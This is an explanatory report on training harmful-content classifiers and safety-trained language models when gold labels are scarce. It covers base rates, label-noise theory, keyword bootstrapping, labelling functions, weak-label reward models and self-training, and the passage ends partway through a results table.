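# Training language models for safety with weak labels and pseudo-labels when annotated harmful data is scarce

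## Why labelled examples of harm are scarce, and what can stand in for them

Companies that run social networks or chatbots need software that can tell harmful text from harmless text. Harmful text includes hate speech, threats, encouragement of suicide and instructions for crimes, though each organisation defines it differently. This software takes two forms. A classifier estimates the probability that a text is harmful, and the operator hides, blocks or sends to a human reviewer any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text, and safety training aims to keep that text harmless, for instance by teaching the model to decline a request or direct a suicidal user to a crisis line.

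Classifiers and language models both learn from examples that people have judged. For a classifier, an example is a text labelled harmful or harmless. For a language model, it is usually a prompt with either an answer that a person wrote for the model to imitate or several answers that a person rated. A gold label is one that comes from careful human annotation and that developers treat as the truth. Training is fully supervised when every example carries a gold label or the label that came with a published benchmark. A weak label is a substitute that comes from a rule, a word list, another model or a prompt. It is easier to produce but error-prone. Gold labels for harm are slow to collect, mainly because most text is harmless, so developers turn to weak labels.

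### How rare harmful text is

The base rate is the share of harmful items in naturally occurring data. To estimate it for a test of a system built on keyword rules, Gao, Kuppersmith and Huang (2017), in *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech Using a Weakly Supervised Two-path Bootstrapping Approach*, labelled 5,000 tweets drawn at random around the 2016 US election and found that 31, or 0.6%, were hateful. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, labelled 240,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and found an average of 0.7%, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. For Kenya, three people labelled each of 20,000 tweets, of which 31 were hateful.

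Broader definitions raise the figure, but not enough to solve the problem. *SOLID* (Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues, 2020), a machine-labelled collection of tweets, puts offensive language of every kind at under 3% of random tweets. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) gives a range of 0.1% to 3%, depending on the label. Higher figures usually come from targeted samples. For example, an often-cited 5.9% for comments on Yahoo Finance comes from a sample that over-represents users whom others had already reported.

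Harmful content can be even rarer in chatbot traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. Dividing 100 by the base rate gives the number of items that annotators must read, on average, to find 100 harmful ones.

| Random sample | Share harmful | Items to read for 100 harmful ones |
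|---|---|---|
| Tweets, US election 2016 (Gao and colleagues) | 0.6% | about 16,700 |
| Tweets, Kenya 2022 (Tonneau and colleagues) | 0.16% (31 in 20,000) | about 64,500 |
| ChatGPT messages, suicidal thoughts or intent (OpenAI) | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| ChatGPT messages, psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.01% | 1,000,000 |

Changes in how content is reviewed can also distort numbers this small. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% within a quarter because the company changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

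The cost of labelling depends on who does it. Founta and colleagues initially paid crowdworkers five cents for ten tweets, and collected five judgements per tweet in their main round. At that rate, 16,700 tweets cost a little over $400. Careful annotation takes more work. Tonneau and colleagues recruited 36 annotators and had them practise on batches of 100 posts until they agreed well enough to begin, and the full set took 720,000 judgements. For mental health, OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal responses, rated the model's responses and gave other advice. Those who rated responses agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

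Tonneau and colleagues warn that reviewing hateful tweets at scale may also harm reviewers through repeated exposure. Annotators see far more hate in a pool that software has already filtered for it than in a random sample, where hateful tweets are scattered among thousands of ordinary ones.

Most dataset builders nevertheless filter, usually by searching for slurs or for topics that attract abuse. This saves labour but narrows the data. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examined a widely used set of about 16,000 tweets that its makers had found through search terms. One author had written 99% of the racist tweets. Many of the sexist ones concerned women as football commentators, so a classifier trained on the set learned to treat "football" and "sport" as signs of abuse. It flagged 70% of 500 new tweets containing those words, although at most 5%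 of the 500 were abusive. Founta and colleagues tried a compromise, drawing seven-eighths of their tweets at random and the rest from strongly negative tweets with at least one offensive word.

More labels of the same narrow kind may not help much. Tonneau and colleagues compared twelve languages and countries and found that detection worked better where existing datasets covered the groups that people actually attack (a correlation of 0.76). The number of labelled examples had no significant relation to performance. Twelve data points are few, but the result matters for any method whose main advantage is producing more labels.

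### What each substitute needs

Methods that use fewer gold labels differ in what they need instead. Semi-supervised learning needs a small set of gold labels and a large stock of unlabelled text. Weak supervision can do without gold labels in training, but someone has to supply a source of labels that take less work to produce. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) describes the most organised version, in which experts write labelling functions, small programs that each vote harmful or harmless on a text, or abstain. A statistical model then merges the votes into training labels. When the votes come from an outside database of known facts, the method is usually called distant supervision. Experts still tend to study a sample of the data while they write the functions, so human effort moves from labelling texts to writing rules. Unsupervised learning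 needs only unlabelled text, so any distinction between harmful and harmless must come from regularities in the text or from what a model learned in earlier training.

Pseudo-labels turn up in several of these settings. A pseudo-label is a weak label that a trained model assigns to unlabelled text and that then serves for training. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, introduced the plain version for neural networks, and *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) treats most later semi-supervised techniques in its field as improvements on it. The network predicts a class for each unlabelled item, and training proceeds as if the most probable class were the true one. The quantity that training minimises is

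total loss = loss on gold labels + *α* × loss on pseudo-labels

where *α* starts at zero, while the network's guesses are still poor, and climbs to 3. With 100 gold-labelled images of handwritten digits, the error on test images fell from 21.9% to 16.2%; with 3,000 it fell from 3.7% to 2.8%. The gain is largest where labels are fewest, which is the appeal for safety work.

Lee explains the gain by the cluster assumption, which holds that items of one class lie close together, with few items in the gaps between classes. Training on confident guesses then pushes the boundary between classes into those gaps. The assumption suits digits well, and the experiment also used the same number of labelled examples for each digit, but it suits harmful text less well. Among the harmless tweets that classifiers scored as most hateful, Tonneau and colleagues found several that would have been hateful with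 a few letters changed, such as a complaint about emigration that would become an attack on emigrants. When the two classes are that close, there may be no gap between them where the boundary could lie.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Accuracy, the share of all items labelled correctly, is nearly useless when harmful items are this rare. If 0.6% of tweets are harmful, a program that labels every tweet harmless is 99.4% accurate. Researchers therefore report precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful items that are flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

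At a base rate of 0.6%, a set of 100,000 tweets contains 600 harmful ones and 99,400 harmless ones. A labeller that is right on 95% of each group flags 570 harmful tweets and 4,970 harmless ones. Its recall is 95%, but its precision is about 10% (570 out of 5,540) and its F1 is about 19%. To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the error rate on harmless tweets would have to drop from 5% to below 0.6%. OpenAI compares its own measurements to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

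On the enriched collection with the football commentators, where 35% of the tweets are abusive, the same labeller would have a precision of about 91%. This difference in base rates explains part of a gap that Tonneau and colleagues measured with average precision, a summary of precision over all levels of recall. Publicly available detectors from 2024 or earlier averaged 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. A detector that ranked tweets at random would score roughly the base rate, under 1%, so 9.4% is still better than chance. Narrow training data also contributes to the gap. A classifier that Wiegand and colleagues trained on the football set reached an F1 of 80.5% on held-out tweets from that set and 60.9% on the less selective collection of Founta and colleagues.

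Precision can also be high even when a system misses much of the harmful content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, but these figures don't measure how much harmful content went unflagged.

### What wrong labels do to a classifier

Weak labels contain mistakes, and their effect depends on the pattern of the mistakes more than on their number. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed the case in which the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. Suppose a labeller marks a share *a* of harmful items harmless and a share *b* of harmless items harmful, and let *p* be the true probability that a given text is harmful. The text can receive the label "harmful" in two ways: it is harmful and the labeller gets it right, or it is harmless and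 the labeller gets it wrong. The probability of that label is therefore

(1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *a* − *b*)*p* + *b*

A classifier trained on plenty of weakly labelled data learns the probability that a text is labelled harmful, rather than the probability *p* that it is harmful. Suppose the labels miss a fraction *a* of harmful texts and wrongly flag a fraction *b* of harmless ones. A classifier that flags texts when the learned probability exceeds one half then flags only those for which *p* exceeds (½ − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*). A cautious keyword list might have *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.01, which puts the cut-off at 0.49/0.59, or about 0.83. A text with a 75% chance of being harmful would not be flagged.

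Anyone who knows *a* and *b* can reverse the damage. At *p* = ½ the noisy probability is 0.305, so flagging everything above 0.305 restores the original decision. Natarajan and colleagues get the same effect by weighting mistakes on the two classes differently in training. When the rates are unknown, they tune the weight by cross-validation.

If the two error rates are equal and below one half, no correction is needed. With *a* = *b* = *e*, the noisy probability is (1 − 2*e*)*p* + *e*, which crosses one half exactly where *p* does. When *e* is one half, the labels carry no information. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise (2022)* extends the result to deep networks in the limit of unlimited data, and notes that unequal rates typically lead to worse decisions.

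This is consistent with the worked case above, where errors of 5% in both directions left nine out of ten flags wrong. The wrong flags are spread thinly over all harmless text, so a plainly harmless tweet is labelled "harmful" about 5% of the time and a plainly hateful one about 95% of the time. With enough examples, a classifier can tell the two rates apart. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, show that for a label error rate *e*, a classifier's excess error on the true labels can be as much as 1/(1 − 2*e*) times its excess error on the noisy ones. That factor is 1.1 when *e* is 5% and 5 when it is 40%. Noisier labels therefore require more data, which is a serious problem when there are only dozens of harmful examples.

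They also show that the protection holds only for a cut-off of one half. An operator who considers a missed threat worse than a false alarm will want a lower cut-off, say *p* = 0.1, and the equivalent cut-off under noisy labels depends on the error rate. Label noise can also change which classifier has the best F1.

All of this concerns random error, meaning mistakes unrelated to a text's content. Systematic error recurs on a recognisable kind of text, so the error rates *a* and *b* vary between texts. Menon and colleagues prove that even this can be harmless if the two rates are equal and below one half on every text. Ambiguous tweets that annotators mislabel in both directions might come close to meeting that condition.

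A keyword list can make labelling errors that more training examples won't correct. Suppose it misses 70% of hateful tweets that rely on stereotype and contain no slur, and never flags similar harmless ones. If such a tweet has probability *p* of being harmful, the list labels it harmful with probability 0.3*p*. This is always below one half, so the ideal classifier for these labels flags none of these tweets. Now suppose the list marks as harmful 80% of the harmless tweets that quote a slur in order to condemn it, and at least 80% of similar harmful ones. The probability of a harmful label then never falls below 0.8, so the classifier flags them all.

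Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would fix the errors in the first group, but the second needs a threshold above 0.8, so no single value works for both. Choosing a separate threshold for each group requires knowing which group a text belongs to and how often the labeller errs there, and noisy labels alone do not provide that information. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves more generally that when labelling errors may depend on both the text and its true class, the error that no method can rule out is proportional to the average noise rate. Getting below that error requires either some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

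## Keyword rules and labelling functions, from 2016

A list of slurs is one of the simplest sources of weak labels. It takes little human work but produces the systematic errors described above. Since 2016, researchers have tried to make such crude rules more useful, either by bootstrapping a classifier from a short list or by combining many rules and estimating how reliable each one is.

### Growing a classifier from 20 slurs

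Gao and colleagues started from online glossaries of slurs. They dropped terms that were outdated or had common innocent meanings, and kept 20 frequent ones. They labelled any tweet containing one of these terms as hateful, which gave them a starting pool of 8,866 tweets from 10 million unlabelled tweets posted in October 2016.

Two programs then learned from the pool in repeated rounds, a design that Gao and colleagues call two-path bootstrapping:

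1. A slur learner looked at every word that occurred at least ten times in the pool. If the word was over 100 times as frequent there as in the unlabelled tweets, it joined the list of slurs, and every tweet containing it joined the pool.
2. An LSTM (long short-term memory network, a neural network that reads a text word by word) trained on the pool as examples of hate and on ten times as many random tweets as examples of harmless text. Unlabelled tweets that it scored at 0.9 or higher also joined the pool.
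3. Both programs started again on the larger pool. The loop was to stop once the LSTM's precision on an existing annotated set fell below 0.6, and it ran for four rounds.

The slur learner uses only single words, while the LSTM can detect hateful meaning that no single word carries. Each therefore supplies the other with examples it would not have found alone. The slur learner found 422 tweets in the first round and 9,895 in the fourth, and the LSTM found 3,490 and 22,768.

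Gao and colleagues evaluated each system on 62 million tweets from the weeks around the election. Annotators checked 1,000 of the tweets each system flagged to measure its precision. To estimate recall, the researchers multiplied precision by the number of flagged tweets, then divided by the number of hateful tweets they expected in the whole set (0.6% of 62 million).

| System | Tweets flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
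|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both paths | 509,897 | 42.2% | 58.0% | 48.9% |
| Slur learner alone | 166,535 | 31.8% | 14.3% | 19.7% |
| LSTM alone | 491,421 | 22.9% | 30.3% | 26.1% |
| LSTM trained on human labels | 62,226 | 79.1% | 13.2% | 22.8% |

The system with both paths found 4.4 times as many hateful tweets as the LSTM trained on human labels. However, the human labels came from the 16,000 tweets with the football commentators, whereas the bootstrapped system had learned from random tweets posted weeks before the test. When Gao and colleagues ran their system on the annotated set, its F1 was 36.5%, compared with 80.5% for a classifier that Wiegand and colleagues trained on the same set. The cut-off of 0.9 also held back the supervised LSTM, which might have gained recall at a lower one. The experiment therefore shows that 20 slurs and fresh unlabelled tweets can beat thousands of human labels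 from a poorly matched source, but not how they compare with human labels on tweets like those in the test.

Recall is also uncertain, because the 0.6% is based on 31 tweets. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.4% to 0.9%, which would put the full system's recall between roughly 40% and 80%. The ranking of the systems doesn't change, since every row uses the same total. Precision is uncertain because one of the two annotators left, so a single person judged most of the samples.

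The LSTM was added to catch hateful tweets that contain no slurs. It flagged 248,714 tweets that the slur list did not match, and subtracting the estimates for the list from those for the whole system suggests that about 27% of them were hateful. This is about 45 times the base rate, but still far too low for removing tweets automatically.

### Semantic drift

A system that learns from its own output can gradually move away from what it was meant to find, which researchers call semantic drift. For example, the slur learner added 306 words to its vocabulary. Of these, 45 were in existing slur databases and 86 were strong slurs that the databases lacked. The other 175 were words from arguments about identity and politics, such as "supremacist" and "Zionism". People who write hateful tweets often use these words, and so do people who criticise or report on them. Once the learner adds such a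 word, every tweet containing it enters the pool as hateful, and the next round looks for words typical of that wider pool.

Ambiguous terms cause more errors. Some slurs are also place names or ordinary nouns, and some groups have reclaimed slurs, so keyword rules can label harmless text as harmful, including text written by the people they are meant to protect.

The high thresholds, the ten-to-one ratio of random to hateful tweets, and the second path were all meant to slow the drift. A mistake spreads less easily if two programs that use different information must both make it, although here either program could add a tweet on its own. Slur matching was 56.5% precise in the joint system and 31.8% precise alone, which supports the design. But the system still needed a set of human labels to determine when to stop, so it could not detect drift on its own.

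### Labelling functions and the label model

The bootstrapped system gave every seed slur equal weight, and a match decided the label. Data programming, which a Stanford group proposed in 2016, allows rules to be unreliable and to contradict one another. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) implemented the idea in working software.

The user writes labelling functions, which are small voting programs. A function might vote harmful on any text that contains a word from a list, or harmless on any text with a strongly positive tone. In *Cheap Learning*, Castro-González, Chung and colleagues (2024) used one that marks a Wikipedia comment as an attack if it exceeds a length limit, because some abusers repeat a phrase until they run out of space. Zhang and colleagues note that an existing classifier or a single crowdworker can also serve as a function. Functions need to be able to abstain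 because a rule is often informative in only one direction. A threat of violence suggests that a text is harmful, but the absence of a threat is only weak evidence that it is harmless.

Snorkel applies all the functions to the unlabelled texts and fits a label model, a statistical model that estimates each function's accuracy from their agreements and disagreements. In *Fast and Three-rious*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed that for a broad class of such models, these accuracies can be estimated from three functions at a time, with a formula instead of a slow numerical search.

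In the simplest case, harmful and harmless texts are equally common, no function abstains, each function is equally accurate on both classes, and the functions make their errors independently. Let *y* be the true class of a text, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, and let *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ be the three votes, also +1 or −1. The product *v*₁*y* is +1 when function 1 is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average over all texts is

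*a*₁ = accuracy − (1 − accuracy) = 2 × accuracy − 1

Without gold labels nobody knows *y*, so nobody can compute this average directly. The average product of two votes, *E*₁₂, needs no gold labels. Because *y* × *y* = 1, the product *v*₁*v*₂ equals (*v*₁*y*)(*v*₂*y*), and for independent errors the average of a product is the product of the averages:

*E*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂, *E*₁₃ = *a*₁*a*₃, *E*₂₃ = *a*₂*a*₃

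Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves *a*₁ squared, so

*a*₁ = √(*E*₁₂ × *E*₁₃ / *E*₂₃)

The equations would hold equally well if every labelling function were wrong more often than right, so the user has to assume that the functions are better than chance on average.

Suppose the true accuracies are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Then the values of *a* are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and the average products are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. An analyst would see functions 1 and 2 agree on 66% of texts, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 54%. The formula gives *a*₁ = √(0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08) = 0.8, which is an accuracy of 0.9. A reliable estimate requires many texts. With 1,000 texts, *E*₂₃ could easily be 0.05 instead of 0.08, and the estimated accuracy would then exceed 100%.

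Now take a text that function 1 calls harmful and the other two call harmless. A majority vote says harmless. The label model multiplies the odds before any vote by a factor for each function, the chance of its vote on a harmful text divided by the chance of that vote on a harmless one:

1 × (0.9/0.1) × (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6) ≈ 2.57

Odds of 2.57 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.72, so the one accurate function outweighs the two poor ones. That calculation assumes even starting odds, but if 5% of texts are harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 19 and the same votes give a probability of only 0.12. Even if all three functions voted harmful, the probability would be only 0.62. The user therefore has to supply the base rate or estimate it, and for rare harms a reliable estimate usually requires gold labels on a random sample.

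The last step is to train an ordinary classifier on these probabilities. A text with a probability of 0.72 counts 72% as a harmful example and 28% as a harmless one. The classifier can learn from words and constructions that no function mentions. In one of Snorkel's medical tasks, all 33 functions abstained on a sentence about a side effect of magnesium, but a neural network trained on the other sentences classified it correctly. Ratner and colleagues tested Snorkel on tasks such as reading medical reports and extracting facts from text, none of which concerned harmful content. On average, their classifiers came within 3.6% of the performance of classifiers trained on large hand-labelled sets.

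Weighting the labelling functions is not always worthwhile. If most texts receive one vote or none, there is little disagreement to resolve, and if every text receives many votes, a simple majority is usually right. In five applications, the label model improved the accuracy of the labels by between 0.1 and 7 percentage points over a majority vote.

### Rules that share their mistakes

Keyword rules often make correlated errors. Slur lists overlap, and even lists with no words in common can fail on the same texts, such as a news report that quotes abuse. The label model has no gold labels, so if it assumes that errors are independent, it counts agreement between rules as evidence of their accuracy.

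The formula above can give very wrong accuracies when some functions are copies of each other. Suppose functions 1 and 2 are two copies of a slur list with an accuracy of 0.6, and function 3 is an independent rule with an accuracy of 0.9. The copies always agree, so *E*₁₂ = 1, while *E*₁₃ and *E*₂₃ are both 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The formula then gives *a*₁ = √(1 × 0.16 / 0.16) = 1, an accuracy of 1 for the slur list, and *a*₃ = √(0.16 × 0.16 / 1) = 0.16, an accuracy of 0.58 for the better rule. Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme example with ten functions. Five are identical and no better than a coin toss, and five are independent and 99% accurate. The model estimates an accuracy of 100% for the identical functions and 50% for the independent ones.

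Users write overlapping functions, often as variations on one search pattern. Snorkel therefore searches for pairs of functions whose votes agree more than their accuracies would explain, and includes those correlations in its model. The search takes about 15 seconds for 100 functions and 10,000 texts. Zhang and colleagues describe software that instead reads the functions' source code to find which ones depend on the same inputs. This would catch two keyword lists that share words, but it could easily miss two unrelated lists that both fail on quoted abuse.

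### Labelling functions on harmful text

Castro-González and colleagues tested labelling functions on about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, 11.7% of which contain a personal attack. They used between 16 and 1,024 gold labels to set the functions' weights, and another 100 to develop the rules. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless comments. When half the training set was attacks and the test set kept the natural rate, labelling functions did best, though most of the methods compared scored between 0.7 and 0.8. But a balanced set of 1,024 comments needs 512 attacks, and at a rate of 11.7% someone would have to read about 4,400 comments to find them. When the training set also kept the natural rate, fine-tuning a small pre-trained language model worked better than labelling functions.

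Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, applied the method to training chatbots rather than classifying texts. A reward model learns from pairs of responses with the better one marked, and its scores guide the training of a language model by reinforcement learning. HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, holds about 169,000 such pairs, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful and less harmful response. Using a tenth of the data, Hauptvogel and colleagues wrote nine functions that each vote for one of the two responses or abstain, and compared the votes with the human choices, which random guessing would match half the time.

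| The function prefers the response with | Coverage (share of pairs with a vote) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| greater length | 88.5% | 52.4% |
| more positive tone | 83.7% | 52.4% |
| harder reading level | 74.5% | 52.7% |
| less varied vocabulary | 50.8% | 53.7% |
| more phrases typical of chosen responses | 27.9% | 54.4% |
| more numbers | 7.0% | 53.3% |
| fewer words from a "harmful" list | 4.4% | 57.8% |
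| fewer words from a "bad" list | 1.9% | 57.3% |
| fewer words from an "offensive" list | 1.3% | 60.0% |

The three word lists, the only functions aimed directly at harm, were the most accurate, but they rarely applied. The label model's combined labels were right on 53.0% of the remaining pairs. According to Menon and colleagues' result on random errors, labels that are wrong 47% of the time can multiply a classifier's excess error by about 17.

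Hauptvogel and colleagues then trained reward models on a small share of the human labels, alone and with varying numbers of weak labels added. They kept the pairs on which the label model was most confident.

| Human-labelled pairs | F1, human labels alone | Best F1 with weak labels added | F1 with all weak labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,472 (10%) | 59.5% | 57.7% | 52.1% |
| 7,236 (5%) | 56.1% | 56.0% | 51.6% |
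| 2,895 (2%) | 53.8% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| 1,448 (1%) | 53.1% | 54.1% | 51.7% |

Weak labels helped only when human labels were fewest, and then by less than one point. That gain is doubtful because each of the two improved figures is the best of nine mixtures, chosen by its score on the evaluation set. Doubling the human-labelled pairs from 7,236 to 14,472 raised F1 by 3.4 points, whereas adding 137,484 weakly labelled pairs to the 7,236 lowered it by 4.5. The experiment did not include a reward model trained on all the human labels, so it does not show how far the best of these models fell short of full supervision.

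The label model's confidence was also much too high. In the run with 7,236 human labels, about half of the weakly labelled pairs had a confidence of at least 0.9. If those confidences had been accurate, at least 69% of all the weak labels would have been correct. Correlated labelling functions are a likely cause. Longer responses tend to repeat words, so the functions for length and for less varied vocabulary often give the same label for the same reason.

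The functions also do not check what a response means. When the question was what year Nebraska joined the union, the label model ranked a reply containing "What year?" above one that gave the year. For a question about how to reach the dark web, it chose the longer, more detailed answer, while the crowdworker chose the shorter one. This systematic error is a risk for safety training, because a rule that rewards length would tend to favour detailed instructions for a crime over a brief refusal.

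The same method did better on three datasets about the general quality of answers. On one of the two rated by GPT-4, the label model was right 64% of the time and the best mixtures gained about two to three points. But a keyword rule that works on one set of preferences can pick the wrong response on another. In both datasets rated by GPT-4, words from the "harmful" list were more common in the preferred responses, so Hauptvogel and colleagues left the word lists out.

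### Rules written by language models

Writing good labelling functions takes expertise and time, and since 2023 researchers have used language models for much of this work. In *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?*, Guan, Chen and Koudas (2023) gave a model 50 unlabelled texts one by one and asked it to classify each and name the keywords or patterns behind its choice. Every suggestion became a candidate function. A filter removed any that were less than 60% accurate on a set of gold labels or that nearly duplicated an earlier one.

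None of the twelve datasets used to test the method concerned harm, and the closest were about spam. On text-message spam, GPT-3.5 wrote about 164 functions with an average accuracy of 91%, while human experts wrote 73 with an average accuracy of 97%. The final classifiers reached an F1 of 82% with GPT-3.5's functions and 86% with the experts'. GPT-3.5's functions did slightly better than the experts' on YouTube spam, but on relations between chemicals and proteins their accuracy was 27%, against 54% for the experts'. Each function typically covered under 4% of the texts.

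Asking a model to write rules instead of labelling every text was mainly a way to save money, because 50 requests are cheaper than thousands. The saving was already small by 2024, when Castro-González and colleagues put the price of classifying 10,000 film reviews with GPT-4 at about £8. On the Wikipedia comments, GPT-4 reached a macro F1 of about 0.8 without any labelled training data. Rules are still easier to inspect, since anyone can read a keyword list and see why it flagged a text.

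Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, combined rules written by GPT-4.1 with small classifiers that were trained on a few gold labels and abstained when unsure. Across eleven datasets, of which spam was again the closest to harmful content, the combination did at least as well as earlier automatic methods. Much of its performance may come from the gold labels. On text-message spam, it scored 0.976 (F1 averaged over the classes, weighted by size), compared with 0.955 and 0.865 for two earlier methods based on rules from language models, but a small neural network trained only on the 77 gold labels scored 0.962. The combination had a clearer advantage over this network on YouTube spam, scoring 0.870 against 0.713 with only 18 gold labels.

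Machine-written rules also make shared mistakes. Lam and colleagues compared ways of merging the rules' votes on three datasets, and a majority vote matched or beat Snorkel's label model on two of them. On a dataset of requests to a voice assistant, the three-function method of Fu and colleagues, which assumed independent errors in this comparison, scored 0.490, while the majority vote scored 0.618.

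Using a more capable model to write the rules made little difference either. On film reviews, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raised the final score from 0.748 to 0.756. One of the earlier systems had produced a rule for restaurant and shop reviews that looked for phrases such as "rude staff" and "terrible". It abstained on a complaint that a business had closed to the public while its storefront still advertised opening hours, because the customer's annoyance was clear from the situation but the review used none of the listed phrases.

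## Self-training from a small labelled set, 2020 to 2024

In self-training, a classifier learns from a small gold-labelled set and then labels more text, which is added to the training data. This method doesn't need labelling rules.

### The teacher and the student

One round has four steps:

1. Train a classifier, the teacher, on the gold labels.
2. Run the teacher on a large stock of unlabelled text to get the probability that each text is harmful.
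3. Keep the texts whose likelier class has a probability above a confidence threshold, such as 0.8, and use that class as the pseudo-label.
4. Train a second classifier, the student, on the gold labels and the pseudo-labels together.

The student can then act as the teacher for another round. According to the survey *Self-Training* (2022), each round keeps only some of the texts because later rounds would have nothing to add if the first teacher labelled everything, and the student would just reproduce the teacher.

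Self-training relies on three assumptions, one of which is the cluster assumption, that a gap with few examples separates the classes. *CAST* (2023), which applies self-training to tabular data, points out that confident but wrong pseudo-labels in this gap keep the student model from learning where it is.

Self-training also assumes that labelled and unlabelled data come from the same distribution. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) tested this with a classifier trained on 400 labelled images of each of six kinds of animal. When the unlabelled images showed other things, adding them could make the classifier worse than training on the labelled images alone. The targets and vocabulary of online abuse change with the news, so this month's unlabelled posts may also differ from the posts labelled last year.

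Finally, the model must be less confident when its labels are wrong, so that most mistakes fall near the boundary between the classes and the confidence threshold removes them. For simple linear classifiers, *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (2020) proves that discarding low-confidence examples helps, although self-training can still settle on a suboptimal boundary.

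### Confirmation bias

A threshold does not filter out mistakes that the teacher makes with high confidence. When a network trains on its own wrong predictions, it grows more confident in them and becomes harder to correct. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) describe this problem in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* and call it confirmation bias.

Suppose the gold labels include ten complaints about immigrants that contain no slur, nine of them harmless and one hateful. A teacher classifier that estimates probabilities by counting these labels will give any similar complaint a 90% probability of being harmless. The unlabelled text contains 100 more such complaints, 50 of them hateful, and the teacher labels all 100 harmless at a confidence threshold of 0.8. The student then trains on 110 complaints, 109 of them labelled harmless, so its confidence rises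 to 99% while its accuracy on the new complaints stays at 50%. Balancing the harmless and hateful labels would have taken eight more gold labels on hateful complaints for the teacher, but would take 108 for the student.

Soft pseudo-labels slow this down. If each of the 100 complaints counts as 90% harmless and 10% hateful, the student's harmless total is 99 out of 110. The student still makes the mistake, but its confidence stays at 90%.

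Arazo and colleagues found the bias in image classification even with soft labels. With 4,000 labelled images in ten classes, plain pseudo-labelling had an error of 11.4%. Training on blends of two images and their labels, which makes a network less confident, lowered the error to 7.2%. With 500 labelled images and blending alone, the error was still 32.1%. A batch of 100 training images then contained only about one gold label, so the pseudo-labels dominated. Arazo and colleagues therefore set a minimum number of gold-labelled images for every batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that the bias worsens with fewer gold labels, and that the accuracy of the earliest pseudo-labels matters most.

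### Nine million tweets labelled by four models

SOLID, the machine-labelled collection of tweets, uses several teachers in order to avoid copying the mistakes of one. Rosenthal and colleagues started from OLID (Offensive Language Identification Dataset), 14,100 tweets that people had labelled at up to three levels:

- Level A: is the tweet offensive?
- Level B: if so, does it insult or threaten a target, or does it only swear?
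- Level C: if it has a target, is that an individual, a group, or something else, such as an organisation?

Gold labels can become scarce when offensive text is divided into narrower categories. OLID has 4,640 offensive tweets, but only 551 have no target, and only 430 target something other than an individual or a group.

Rosenthal and colleagues trained four models of different designs on OLID, an approach known as democratic co-training. The simplest compares how often words and word pairs occur in each class. The others are FastText, a shallow neural network that also uses parts of words; an LSTM; and BERT, a language model that Google had pre-trained on a large amount of text. Models of different designs should make different mistakes, so their average should be more reliable than most of them alone. The four models scored nine million tweets, which the researchers had found by searching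 for common words such as "the" and "of" to avoid favouring offensive tweets. For each tweet, SOLID records the average of the four confidence scores and how much they differ.

The resulting labels mark about 16% of the tweets as offensive, although Rosenthal and colleagues put the natural rate below 3%. OLID counts all profanity as offensive, which may explain part of the difference, but part is probably labelling error. The labels were mostly right where the four models agreed. Of the 2,380 tweets that all four models classed as offensive with high confidence, annotators judged 193 (8%) harmless. When the confidence was lower, they judged 165 of 835 (20%) harmless.

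The researchers trained only on tweets with an average offensiveness score below 0.20 or above 0.70. To limit computation, they trained BERT on just 20,000 of the nine million tweets at levels A and B, and found using more did not help. The table gives macro F1 on OLID's test set.

| Task | BERT, OLID only | BERT, with SOLID | FastText, OLID only | FastText, with SOLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: offensive or not | 0.816 | 0.809 | 0.662 | 0.720 |
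| B: targeted or not | 0.687 | 0.729 | 0.470 | 0.591 |
| C: kind of target | 0.589 | 0.643 | 0.590 | 0.515 |

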